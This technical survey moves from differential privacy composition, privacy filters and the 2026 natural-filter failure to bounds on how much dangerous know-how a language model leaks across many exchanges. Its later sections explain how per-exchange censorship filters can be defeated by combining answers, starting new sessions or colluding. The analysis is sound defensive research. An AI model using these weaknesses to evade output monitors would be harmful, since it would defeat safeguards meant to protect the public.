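Dwork and Yekhanin showed that, for a broad class of systems including published tables and synthetic data sets, a keeper cannot protect a file by giving wild answers to some questions if slightly more than half of the answers are good. The outsider works out one person's bit at a time, and the work for each bit does not increase with the size of the file. The questions must give people different weights, and the errors in the good answers must be smaller than the largest weight, a restriction that Dwork and Yekhanin regard as the weakest point of their result. The proportion of good answers cannot be lowered to one half, because a keeper who answers half the questions from the true file and half from its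 mirror image, with every 0 and 1 exchanged, reveals nothing about anyone.

These theorems show that no procedure can clean a file once and then permit accurate answers to any later question, as many statisticians had hoped. They still allow accurate answers to a few questions, or rough answers to many. Steinke and Ullman's rule of thumb is that an attack is probably possible if the number of published values is much larger than the number of people.

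### Two safe tables and one exposed patient

Many data publishers have coarsened their data instead of adding noise. Under *k-anonymity*, a publisher blurs characteristics such as age and postcode until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows Alice's age and postcode then can't narrow her record down to fewer than k candidates.

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of Alice, a 28-year-old who has visited two hospitals. One publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous table. Four records in the first table could be hers, as could six in the second, and each group contains several diagnoses. Only one diagnosis appears in both groups, so anyone who knows that she visited both hospitals can work out her diagnosis. Each hospital met its standard, and neither could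 have found the problem by examining its own table.

How often this happens depends on how varied the protected values are. Suppose there are 50 equally common diagnoses, and the four patients in Alice's first group, including Alice, all have different ones. The chance that none of the five other patients in her second group shares a diagnosis with any of the other three in her first is 0.94⁵, or about 73 per cent. With only 10 diagnoses, it falls to 17 per cent.

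Stricter versions of the standard also fail. One, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different protected values. Another, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Both test only one table, so neither accounts for what an outsider can learn by intersecting two. Ganta and colleagues found that differential privacy does resist this kind of combination.

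### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces an answer, where k-anonymity is a property of the answer itself. Let x and x′ be two files that differ in one person's record, and let M be a randomised procedure that takes a file and returns an output. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

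Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the *privacy loss*. At ε = 0.1, replacing Alice's record with junk changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. The maximum factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

The usual way to achieve this for a numerical answer is the *Laplace mechanism*. The keeper first works out the *sensitivity* s, the most that one person's record could change the true answer, which is 1 for a count. The keeper then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale s/ε, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|/s). In the insurer's case, the probability of publishing a particular figure y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 417|) if the newcomer has the condition and e^(−ε|y − 416|) otherwise. The distances from y to 417 and to 416 differ by at most 1, so the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the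 noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which matters little in a count of thousands.

Differential privacy would work much less well for the salary file from the beginning. If the office caps recorded salaries at £200,000, one record can change a total by £200,000, and at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of £2 million. Noise that large would hide a total of £612,000 for twelve people. Differential privacy can't make detailed statistics about a dozen people both safe and useful, but it does make the difficulty visible before anyone publishes them.

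Two features of the definition especially help protect against an outsider who combines answers. The guarantee does not depend on what the outsider already knows, so it holds even if they have every other record in the file. And no calculation on an output can increase its privacy loss, because someone without access to the file can only rework what the procedure has already released.

A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, the ε limit may fail with probability δ. δ must be chosen carefully, because a system that published the entire file one time in a million, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests a δ of at most 10⁻⁶ with an ε of around 1.

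### The basic rule: losses add

*Composition* is the way the losses from several releases combine. Suppose a keeper releases k outputs, each with independent noise and a loss of at most ε. For any series of outputs y₁, …, yₖ and any two files x and x′ that differ in one record,

Pr[y₁, …, yₖ | x] / Pr[y₁, …, yₖ | x′] = (Pr[y₁ | x] / Pr[y₁ | x′]) × … × (Pr[yₖ | x] / Pr[yₖ | x′]) ≤ e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

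The total loss is therefore at most kε or, if the individual losses differ, at most their sum. This proof gives the keeper a limit on what all the answers together reveal about a person, however the outsider combines them. The size rules of the 1970s never gave such a limit.

The bound also holds when the answers come from different files. *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) models an adversary who chooses a new pair of databases and a new procedure at every step. One database in each pair contains Bob's real record, and the other contains junk in its place. The bound limits how well the adversary can tell from all the outputs whether Bob's real data went in. If Alice's two hospitals had each published with a loss of 0.5, her total would have been at most 1, even if neither hospital knew that the other had published anything.

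To keep the total at ε, the keeper has to give each of k answers a share of ε/k, so the noise in each answer grows in proportion to k. Steinke shows that nobody can improve on this rule without relaxing the definition. Suppose each answer is instead given a share of ε, Alice's presence raises each of the k counts by 1, and the noise happens to be positive every time. Each answer then favours the file with Alice in it by the full factor e^ε, and the combined factor is exactly e^(kε).

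That example also suggests a solution, because the noise is positive in all k answers with probability only 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 answers.

### Why the total usually grows like √k

Dwork and colleagues asked what happens if the keeper accepts a small probability δ′ of exceeding the limit. Their answer, known as *advanced composition*, is that k releases with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most

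ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

except with probability δ′. If the releases have their own failure probabilities of δ, those add up too, giving kδ + δ′ altogether.

The reason is that losses from different outputs partly cancel. The loss from an output y is ln(Pr[y | x] / Pr[y | x′]), which is positive if y makes Alice's real record look more likely and negative if y makes it look less likely. Noise makes both kinds of output possible. Each loss lies between −ε and ε, so the running total behaves like a walk in which most steps forward are soon offset by steps back. After k steps of size ε, such a walk has typically moved about ε√k, rather than kε.

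The walk drifts forward slightly, because on average the evidence favours the truth. Dwork and colleagues proved that the average loss per release is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² for small ε. Steinke's later analysis halves this to ε²/2 and gives a total of ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε²/2. In either formula, the first term accounts for unlucky walks and the second for the drift.

With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, √(2 ln(1/δ′)) is about 5.26. Two cases show the effect:

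| Number of queries | ε per query | Basic rule | Dwork and colleagues | Steinke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.31 | 5.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.26 | 5.76 |

The second case has a hundred times as many queries, each with ten times the noise, yet the total privacy loss hardly changes. Under the basic rule, it would grow tenfold.

The basic rule sometimes gives a tighter bound than Dwork and colleagues' advanced composition. At ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, it gives a lower total for fewer than 35 queries, because the allowance for bad luck in advanced composition outweighs the saving. After about 2,500 queries, the drift term exceeds that allowance, and from then on the advanced composition total grows almost in proportion to k. If each query has an ε above about 0.69, advanced composition never beats the basic rule. The √k saving therefore mainly helps keepers who give many very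 noisy answers.

Under this rule, the amount of noise that suffices is close to the amount Dinur and Nissim proved necessary. Suppose a keeper wants to publish a million counts from a file of a million people with a total ε of 1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Steinke's formula shows that noise with a standard deviation of about 7,600 per count is enough. That is within a factor of eight of √n, which is 1,000, and would change a count of 500,000 by about 1.5 per cent. Under the basic rule, each count would need noise larger than the number of people in the file. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* likewise reports that a variant of differential privacy achieves the limits that the attacks establish.

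If each answer gets its own noise, the answers still become useless as the number of counts approaches n². A keeper who knows the questions beforehand can do much better by building one noisy summary of the file and reading every answer from it, since reading from the summary adds no privacy loss. Dwork and colleagues constructed summaries that answer far more counting questions than there are people in the file, with errors of roughly √n times logarithmic factors. The obstacle is computing time, which grows with the number of possible records, and forty yes/no characteristics already allow about a trillion.

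### What a given total means for an outsider's guess

A total of 6.3 sounds much better than 10, but how much better depends on how hard the secret was to guess in the first place. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, proved a bound that makes this explicit. If an outsider would have guessed one person's secret with probability p without seeing any output, then after seeing outputs with a total loss of ε the probability is at most

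e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

| Total ε | p = 1 in 2 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 6.3 | 99.8% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 69% | 2% |

These figures leave out δ. For a yes/no diagnosis that the outsider considers equally likely either way, neither 6.3 nor 10 gives useful protection in the worst case, but for a four-digit code the difference between them is large. Two services that state the same ε may therefore offer very different protection, and a member of the public can't tell from ε alone which kind they have.

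Actual outsiders may learn much less than the bound allows. Swanberg and colleagues note that many deployed systems use values of ε for which the worst-case guarantee provides almost no protection, yet the best attacks fail when the attacker knows slightly less than the theory assumes. Operators often cite those failures to defend their settings, which is risky because someone may find a better attack after the data are released and can no longer be withdrawn. A bound that accounts for the outsider's prior knowledge seems a sounder basis for choosing a large ε, but it requires an estimate of p, and a keeper who underestimates what outsiders know will overstate the protection.

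### Choosing the next question after seeing the last answer

Real users choose each question after reading the previous answer. Some privacy tests become unreliable when users choose questions this way, even though each answer passes.

Steinke and Ullman describe two procedures that are each safe "on average", that is, when the data look random to the outsider. The first returns a list of everyone's secret bits, each altered so that it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The second takes a list of guesses from the user and returns the whole file if they match it noticeably better than chance, and nothing otherwise. On random data, a user is very unlikely to produce a list that good unaided, so the second procedure is safe on average. But the first procedure's output is good enough, so a user who submits it to the second will almost certainly get the entire file.

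After the first answer, the data no longer look random to the user, so the test's assumption no longer holds. Differential privacy makes no such assumption. Its inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbouring files and every output, which rules out the second procedure. In the proof of the basic rule, each factor becomes the probability of an output given all earlier outputs, and e^ε still limits it. The advanced rule also holds. The steps of the walk are no longer independent, but Dwork and colleagues used Azuma's inequality, which covers walks whose next step depends on the path so far.

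Both rules apply only if the keeper fixes the number of questions and the privacy loss from each one at the start, although the user may choose the questions along the way.

### Filters that stop and odometers that report

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that analysts seldom meet that condition. One analyst may keep asking until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold, so the number of questions depends on the answers. Another may see a promising result and want to use more of the remaining allowance on a precise follow-up.

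They defined two devices for such cases. A *privacy filter* halts the exchange before the total loss can exceed a ceiling set by the keeper, except with some small probability. A *privacy odometer* has no ceiling, but after each answer it gives an upper bound on the loss so far. With high probability, all of these bounds are correct at once.

Rogers and colleagues proved that the basic rule needs no change, since adding up the losses actually incurred gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. They also showed that putting the losses incurred so far into the advanced formula can give a false bound. The formula allows a failure probability of δ′ at a point fixed in advance, but a user who can stop at any time has many chances to stop when the walk is unusually high. A deviation that would be very improbable at the hundredth answer is more probable somewhere among the first million.

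An odometer has to be right at all those points, so it must report somewhat more than the advanced formula would. Rogers and colleagues proved that some of this excess is unavoidable. Their odometer exceeds the formula by a factor that grows no faster than √(log log n), where n is the number of records. For a million records, that expression is only about 1.6. A filter avoids the growing factor because it only has to enforce one ceiling, but the first filters had such large constants that few people could use them.

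Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of that penalty. Their filter keeps a running sum of the squares of the losses, ε₁² + ε₂² + …, and lets the user continue as long as the next answer would not take

√(2 ln(1/δ) × sum of squares) + ½ × sum of squares

above the ceiling. This is the same total that Steinke's formula gives when everything is fixed in advance, so in this setting the freedom to change plans costs essentially nothing.

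Suppose the ceiling is 5.76 and δ is 10⁻⁶, which allows the squares of the ε values to add up to 1. A user could ask 100 questions at ε = 0.1 or 10,000 at ε = 0.01. They could also ask 50 at 0.1 and, if the results are disappointing, use the rest of the budget on 5,000 at 0.01. An answer with a tenth of the noise uses a hundred times as much of the budget, so a user who starts with rough answers and saves precise ones for the few questions that need them will get much more from the same file. Whitehouse and colleagues also built better odometers, which can match advanced composition at one point chosen beforehand or come within a very slowly growing factor of it at every point.

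This kind of filter decides whether to halt based only on the losses declared for each question. Like a simulatable auditor, it does not use the true answer. Even if several users share one filter, a sudden halt cannot reveal more about anyone's record than the budget already allows.

Services that deal with many people at once raise a further difficulty, because a user can hold several conversations in parallel and use an answer from one to choose a question in another. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) extends Whitehouse and colleagues' filter to that case.

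### A shortcut that failed in 2026

A single number such as ε describes a procedure only crudely, because two procedures can have the same ε even though one almost always reveals less. Engineers therefore often use exact accounting, which keeps the full probability distribution of each procedure's loss and combines the distributions numerically. This is valid and gives the tightest possible total when the plan is fixed in advance. The obvious next step was a filter, now known as the *natural filter*, that combines the exact distributions of the answers given so far and halts when the result crosses the budget.

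Two groups independently proved in 2026 that it does not work in general. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to procedures that cannot be ranked on a single scale. An outsider trying to tell whether Alice is in a file may wrongly conclude that she is (a false alarm) or that she isn't (a miss). Exact accounting records the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. This gives a curve for each procedure, and the curves of two procedures may cross. One procedure then reveals more to an outsider who tolerates few false alarms, and the other reveals more to an outsider who tolerates many.

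In the counterexample, the user gets a first answer and then has two ways to continue. One has two moderately revealing steps, and the other has one step that reveals almost nothing and one that reveals a great deal. Either continuation stays within the budget if it is fixed in advance. But a user who sees the first answer before choosing can pick whichever continuation is then more useful, and the resulting mixture reveals more than the budget permits. The filter misses this because it checks only the path the user took, not the path they would have taken after a different first answer. Every step is of a type that is standard in training machine-learning models privately, so the problem is not confined to artificial cases.

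Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, worked out when the natural filter is safe. Apart from some degenerate procedures that nobody uses, it is safe for every budget only if all the available procedures, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from less to more revealing. Hardly any realistic collection meets this condition. Even the collection of all ordinary ε-differentially private procedures fails it, because the curves of their combinations can cross.

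Regehr and colleagues proved, however, that when the natural filter enforces a budget of (ε, δ), the true guarantee is worse only by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. A keeper who has been using this filter therefore has less protection than claimed, but still has some. Filters based on a single number remain valid, including simple addition of ε and the sum of squares used by Whitehouse and colleagues.

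Both groups offered partial replacements. Regehr and colleagues improved a filter based on Gaussian noise. In the average case, it permits about 57 per cent more ordinary queries over a long series than the simple version does. Tran and colleagues derived an approximate filter for private model training that beats the existing one in extreme settings but underestimates the loss in realistic ones. The older, looser filters look like the right choice for an operator who needs a guarantee today.

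### What a keeper has to supply

All of these theorems need a number for the privacy loss of each release, and an exact answer has no finite loss. If a hospital publishes a count of exactly 417, that output has probability 1 under the true file and probability 0 under a neighbouring file with 416, so no finite ε can bound the ratio between them. The same is true of a deterministic filter that reads each answer and passes it unchanged. Even if it judges every answer harmless, those judgments don't provide finite losses to add up.

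The keeper must also specify what the secret is. The definition protects whatever differs between two neighbouring files, normally one person's record. If Alice has five records in a file that protects single records, her loss can be five times the stated ε. The same applies to a fact that any of five relatives' records would reveal. The definition deliberately gives no protection to anything that shows up throughout the file, so that researchers can learn about the population while individuals stay hidden. This suits a medical register much better than a model's know-how, which may rest on thousands of documents with no single record to hide.

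Finally, somebody has to keep one account for all the releases. The composition theorems give Alice's total across any number of hospitals, but a third hospital can still publish and add to it. The US Census Bureau could set a single ceiling for its 2020 tables because it controlled every table drawn from the same confidential file. If a service gives each user a separate budget of 1 and fifty users collude, the basic rule guarantees only a total limit of 50. Resetting one user's budget every month raises the limit to 12 after a year, since the user still has all the earlier answers.

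## Proofs about model outputs: can know-how be given a budget?

A data keeper who adds noise to a count can put a number on the privacy loss from releasing it. A language model's free-text answers seldom come with such a number, so an operator needs another quantity to add up across exchanges. The operator could use bits of information, because there is a proof that nobody can reliably guess a secret without collecting a minimum number of bits about it.

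### How many exchanges a secret takes

*Mutual information* measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. Let V be a secret and Y an answer. Before the answer, an outsider's uncertainty about V is H(V), which is log₂K bits if V has K equally likely values. Afterwards, the average uncertainty is H(V | Y). The mutual information is the difference:

I(V; Y) = H(V) − H(V | Y).

A random four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, or 13.3 bits of uncertainty. An answer that gives the first digit leaves 1,000 candidates, or 10.0 bits, so it reveals 3.3 bits. The answer to "Is it 7391?" is nearly always no, which rules out one candidate. On average, the answer to that question reveals only 0.0015 bits.

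Fano's inequality converts bits into a limit on guessing. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it through the uncertainty that remains once the outsider has made a guess. Suppose the guess is wrong with probability p, and somebody then reveals the truth in two steps:

1. They say whether the guess was right. This is a yes or a no, so it is worth at most 1 bit.
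2. If it was wrong, they name the true value. This is worth at most log₂K bits and happens with probability p, so on average it adds at most p log₂K.

After the guess, then, at most 1 + p log₂K bits of uncertainty remained. The outsider started with log₂K, and no calculation on the answers can add information about V, so the answers themselves must have supplied at least (1 − p) log₂K − 1 bits. If each exchange leaks at most I bits, the number of exchanges N must satisfy

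N ≥ ((1 − p) log₂K − 1) / I.

Suppose each answer leaks at most 0.1 bits about the four-digit code, and the outsider wants to be right nine times in ten. The outsider then needs at least (0.9 × 13.3 − 1)/0.1, or 110 exchanges. An operator who allows only 109 exchanges across all accounts has a proof that nobody can reach that accuracy, however they combine the answers. For an eight-digit code, the minimum is 230. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for approximate guesses, which divides K, the number of possible values, by the number close enough to count as correct. If any guess within 50 of the code will do, 101 values count as correct and the minimum falls to 50 exchanges.

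The hard part is finding a valid I. Bits add up across exchanges if each answer depends only on the secret, the current question and fresh randomness, even if the outsider chooses each question after reading the last answer. But Scarlett and Cevher warn that values which were equally likely at the start may not be so later. Imagine a system that releases a 1,000-bit file to anyone who enters a ten-bit password, and that also answers questions about single bits of the password. At the start, trying a password reveals about 0.99 bits on average, because it has one chance in 1,024 of releasing the file, and asking about one bit of the password reveals exactly 1 bit. With I = 1, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,000 exchanges to learn the password and the file, but 11 are enough, ten for the password and one for the file. The cap on I must therefore hold whatever the outsider has already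 learned.

The channel's capacity is always a valid value for I, since an answer that can take M different forms reveals at most log₂M bits. For free text, that limit is the length of the answer in bits, which is thousands for a paragraph and too many to guarantee that a small secret stays protected. An experiment can't supply I either, because the theorem requires an upper limit and a measured leak, such as the one Holtzman and West found in short stories, is a lower limit.

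Mutual information is also an average, so a system can satisfy the cap in the example and still reveal the whole code in a single exchange. If it prints the code in one exchange out of 133, chosen at random, and reveals nothing in the others, it leaks an average of 0.1 bits per exchange.

### A shorter formula that fails for short secrets

This form of Fano's bound gives no useful minimum for a secret with only two values, because (1 − p) × 1 − 1 is never above zero. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the exact version, in which the answers must supply at least 1 − H₂(p) bits. Here H₂(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)), which is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. To guess a yes/no secret correctly nine times in ten, an outsider needs at least 0.53 bits, or at least six exchanges at 0.1 bits each.

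*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives a simpler minimum of log₂(1/p)/I exchanges. It presents this as a theorem that holds for any kind of secret and any prior probabilities, even if the outsider adapts each question to earlier answers. The theorem requires only that each reply depend on the question, the secret and fresh randomness. An operator could apply it without knowing K.

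The theorem is false for a yes/no secret that the model reveals when asked. The reply carries 1 bit, so I = 1, and one exchange brings the error to zero, yet the formula requires ten exchanges for an error of one in a thousand. The example meets every condition in the theorem. An earlier version of the paper also assumed that secret-answer pairs are independent across exchanges, which a single exchange satisfies automatically.

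The formula can fail even when no single reply is conclusive. Suppose each reply to a yes/no question is correct with probability 0.75, independently of the others, and so carries 0.19 bits. According to the formula, an outsider needs 53 exchanges to reduce the chance of error to one in a thousand. But an outsider who asks 33 times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less often than that.

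The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, by which the number of leaked bits is at least the secret's initial uncertainty minus its remaining uncertainty. They then assert that the remaining uncertainty is below log₂(1/p) and conclude that at least log₂(1/p) bits leak. That doesn't follow, because an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty doesn't bound the leak unless the initial uncertainty is known.

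The separate formula for K equally likely secrets is the Fano bound given above, and it is correct. The short formula follows from it when K is large enough (about 2,000 or more for p = 0.001). In that range the short formula is valid but weaker. For the four-digit code in the earlier example, it gives a minimum of 34 exchanges instead of 110. For a diagnosis or any other yes/no fact, the short formula overstates how many exchanges are safe, so an operator could think nine are safe when the first reveals the secret.

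### Charging only for forbidden conclusions

Fano's bound counts everything an answer reveals about V. Glukhov and colleagues wanted a limit that counts only the harmful part. They start with a forbidden question, a set A of impermissible answers to it, and the probability an outsider gives each answer beforehand. They then sum their score for a rise in belief from p₀ to p₁, p₁ × log(p₁/p₀), over all the answers in A. An outsider who becomes certain of a harmless wrong answer has learned nothing forbidden, so that belief adds nothing to the score, although ordinary mutual information would count it as a leak.

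*Information censorship* is a ceiling on the average of this score. A mechanism provides it with an allowance of ε over k exchanges if the average leakage is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every outsider in a specified collection. (Here ε is a number of bits, not the privacy loss.) Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues begin with a mechanism that keeps each single exchange within ε, and give this bound on the total:

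total leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ.

The first term adds up what each exchange leaks by itself. Dⱼ measures how much information answer j shares with the earlier answers once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed.

Suppose a company will close either its northern or its southern plant, and a model must not reveal which. An outsider thinks the two equally likely and has no idea which of two managers, Ruiz and Okafor, runs which plant. One answer includes the fact that Ruiz's plant will close, and another that Ruiz runs the northern plant. Each answer alone leaves the odds even, so kε is zero, but together they reveal that the northern plant will close, a leak of 1 bit. D₂ accounts for that bit because, if the northern plant will close, the first answer determines the second.

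Glukhov and colleagues point out that the D terms vanish if the model's answers are independent, or fully determined, once the forbidden answer is fixed. This condition could hold if every answer followed from a single true value, but it doesn't hold for the plants, where the answers also depend on who runs what. Know-how is usually like the plants, because its parts are linked by other facts that the outsider lacks. The D terms then contain the cumulative leakage, and an operator can't calculate them by examining each exchange separately.

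The bound is for separate conversations. An outsider can start a new one for every question, so Glukhov and colleagues assume that the mechanism has no access to earlier exchanges. This makes it a randomised per-exchange filter. The theorem also treats the k questions as fixed in advance, whereas composition in differential privacy covers users who choose each question after reading the previous answer.

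A more basic problem is that the theorem can miss leakage that appears only when answers are combined. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a lock keeps one three-digit code permanently and that it takes a new random code each day. The only forbidden conclusion is that the code changes. Either day's code alone leaves the odds even, so each answer scores zero. The D term is also zero. If the code changes, Monday's code gives no information about Tuesday's, and if it is permanently 417, both answers are already determined. The theorem therefore allows no leakage. But if Monday's and Tuesday's codes differ, the outsider knows that the code changes, and the average leakage is about half a bit.

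This happens because the outsider learns from Monday's answer which permanent code is still possible. That conclusion is permitted, so the score leaves it out, but combined with Tuesday's answer it yields a forbidden one. The last step of the published proof sums over all conclusions, although the definition includes only the impermissible ones. The bound does hold if ε covers every conclusion, as ordinary mutual information does. Each code then counts for about 5 bits and the limit for two is about 10, which is correct but very loose. A sound total seems to require counting harmless learning, which the score was designed to leave out.

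The case for measuring leakage over whole sets of answers still holds. Glukhov and colleagues found in experiments that a filtered model's answers could still considerably increase another model's confidence in forbidden answers.

### One real answer in two hundred

Glukhov and colleagues adapted *randomised response*, a technique survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, to show that information censorship is achievable. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. If the most revealing possible answer leaks L bits on average, setting t to ε/L keeps the leakage from each exchange within ε bits.

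Counting every conclusion in the leakage avoids the problem with the lock. Suppose an operator allows 1 bit of leakage in total over 100 exchanges, the worst answer leaks 2 bits, and the answers are independent. Each exchange gets 0.01 bits, so t is 0.01/2, and the mechanism lets through one real answer in 200.

The empty replies reveal nothing, because t is the same for every question and the draw doesn't depend on the answer. An operator who exempted harmless questions would have to identify them without looking at the secret, as the simulatable auditors of Kenthapadi and colleagues do.

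The guarantee limits only the average, so it is weaker than it sounds. An outsider who uses all 100 exchanges has a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one real answer, which may be worth twice the whole allowance, and a 9 per cent chance of getting two or more. An operator who wanted a limit of 1 bit in every case could never release the 2-bit answer. Fifty colluding outsiders with 100 exchanges each would get 25 real answers on average.

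A history-aware monitor could use the same allowance far more sensibly. It could answer freely while the questions used almost none of it and stop when the total approached 1 bit, much as a privacy filter does. But it would need a reliable upper limit on how much each answer uses, given all the earlier ones, and nobody has shown how to calculate that for free text.

### What honest users lose

Randomised response applies equally to honest users and outsiders. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if empty replies are worthless, the mechanism preserves exactly a fraction t of the model's usefulness. In the example, t is 0.5%.

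They also prove a limit for any mechanism that keeps a single exchange within ε. It concerns an honest user who wants to learn the answer to a question of their own, and it measures usefulness as the number of bits the exchange provides about that answer. This is at most

ε + H(honest answer | forbidden answer) + P.

The middle term is how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the honest one. P is what the exchange reveals about permissible answers to the forbidden question. If there are several forbidden questions, the lowest of their limits applies.

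Take a student whose question has eight equally likely answers, or 3 bits of uncertainty. The theorem gives very different limits depending on how closely the question is related to the forbidden one:

| Relation to the forbidden question | Middle term | Most the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3 bits | All 3 bits |
| Knowing the forbidden answer would leave two of the eight | 1 bit | 1 bit + ε + P |
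| The same question | 0 | ε + P |

In the first case the theorem imposes no restriction, because nobody can learn more than 3 bits about a question that has only 3 bits of uncertainty. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. Their theorem supports this where honest and forbidden questions overlap, as they do for a virologist or a computer security tester. It doesn't show that the model must become less useful to someone asking about tax or baking. The loss of 199 answers in 200 comes from applying the worst case to every question, which the general theorem doesn't require.

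So the trade-off is real, but it applies only to related subjects. How narrowly the operator can limit it depends on how well they can tell which subjects are unrelated. For example, a question about who runs the northern plant seems to have nothing to do with closures until another answer connects them.

### An allowance relative to a safe model

Work on copyright offers a different way to budget a model's output. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) calls a model *k-near access-free* if, on every prompt, its output distribution stays within k bits of that of a "safe" model trained without the protected work. Under the stricter of the paper's two measures, no output can be more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it would be from the safe model. If the safe model would reproduce a certain poem by accident with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, a model with k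 = 20 does so with probability at most 2⁻²⁸⁰.

That is a strong guarantee for one prompt. Over several prompts the factors multiply, as in basic composition for differential privacy, so the allowances in bits add. After 15 prompts, the total is 300 bits and the limit on the poem's probability has risen to 1, so the guarantee no longer restricts it.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a per-output allowance does not bound the total leakage when the number of outputs is unlimited. He constructed models that satisfy the definition but reveal k bits of their training data in reply to each of a fixed series of prompts, so a user who knows nothing about the data can recover protected text word for word. Cohen also showed that the main algorithm of Vyas and colleagues can, with some training methods, reproduce a work in response to a single prompt that describes only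 its ideas. These are worst cases, and he accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

Differentially private training avoids the problem because it adds noise only while the model is learning. Later answers are computed from the finished model, so more prompts do not increase the privacy loss. Cohen proved that such training protects a user who would be unlikely to copy a work in a "clean room", where the model's training data excludes that work and everything derived from it. With a privacy loss of 1, for instance, a one-in-a-million chance of copying a particular work in the clean room becomes at most 2.7 in a million with the real model.

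The proof requires that no two items in the training data derive from the same copyrighted work. Cohen agrees with critics that cleaning data to this standard is unrealistic for the large datasets used to train general-purpose models, though it may be possible for smaller datasets.

To apply the comparison to know-how, an operator could train the safe model without any documents on a dangerous subject. In copyright, each work has its own safe model, so the provider cannot simply release one of them. A single dangerous subject would need only one safe model, which the operator could release to the public while keeping the full model for vetted users. This would limit the public model's training on the subject, but the model might still infer some of the know-how from its other training data.

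### Why know-how has no fixed size in bits

Vyas and colleagues observe that leaking a few bits can seriously breach privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright, which protects only works with a certain minimum of content. The amount of know-how that does harm can be as small as in the privacy case, as large as in the copyright case, or anywhere in between, depending on who receives it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes, so 208 yes/no answers would be enough to transmit them. They are useful only to someone who has that model, which already contained nearly everything needed. The result also depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers; training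 on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. A limit of a few hundred bits would therefore stop a beginner from learning a trade, but might not stop a well-equipped outsider from obtaining the one adjustment they lacked.

Shannon's theory, which defines mutual information, also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses coded messages intercepted from an enemy to illustrate the problem. By Shannon's measure, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because unlimited computation could break the code. But someone who can't break the code can use almost none of that information.

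Despite this, Fano's bound remains valid when the secret is a random code or a patient's record, since a limit that holds for an observer with unlimited computing power also holds for weaker ones. For know-how, however, counting bits can understate the leak. The prime factors of a very large public number follow from the number itself, so an observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about them. A model that printed them would leak zero bits, although they might be very valuable to someone unable to calculate them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. Its input was a short set of rules and a simple training procedure, so by the standard measures it learned almost nothing.

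A budget in Shannon bits would also count as zero bits any procedure that a sufficiently patient expert could derive from public science, because it doesn't measure the labour that the model saves.

Xu and colleagues propose a measure of information that depends on the observer. They specify which prediction methods the observer can use, and define usable information as how much an answer improves the best prediction those methods can make. Processing an answer, for example by decoding it, can increase its usable information. This matches what people ordinarily mean by learning something, but it makes the total across many answers harder to bound. An encrypted file and its key may each be useless alone, yet together they reveal the file's contents. An operator would also have to guess which methods outsiders have now and which they will have later, when they will still have the old answers.

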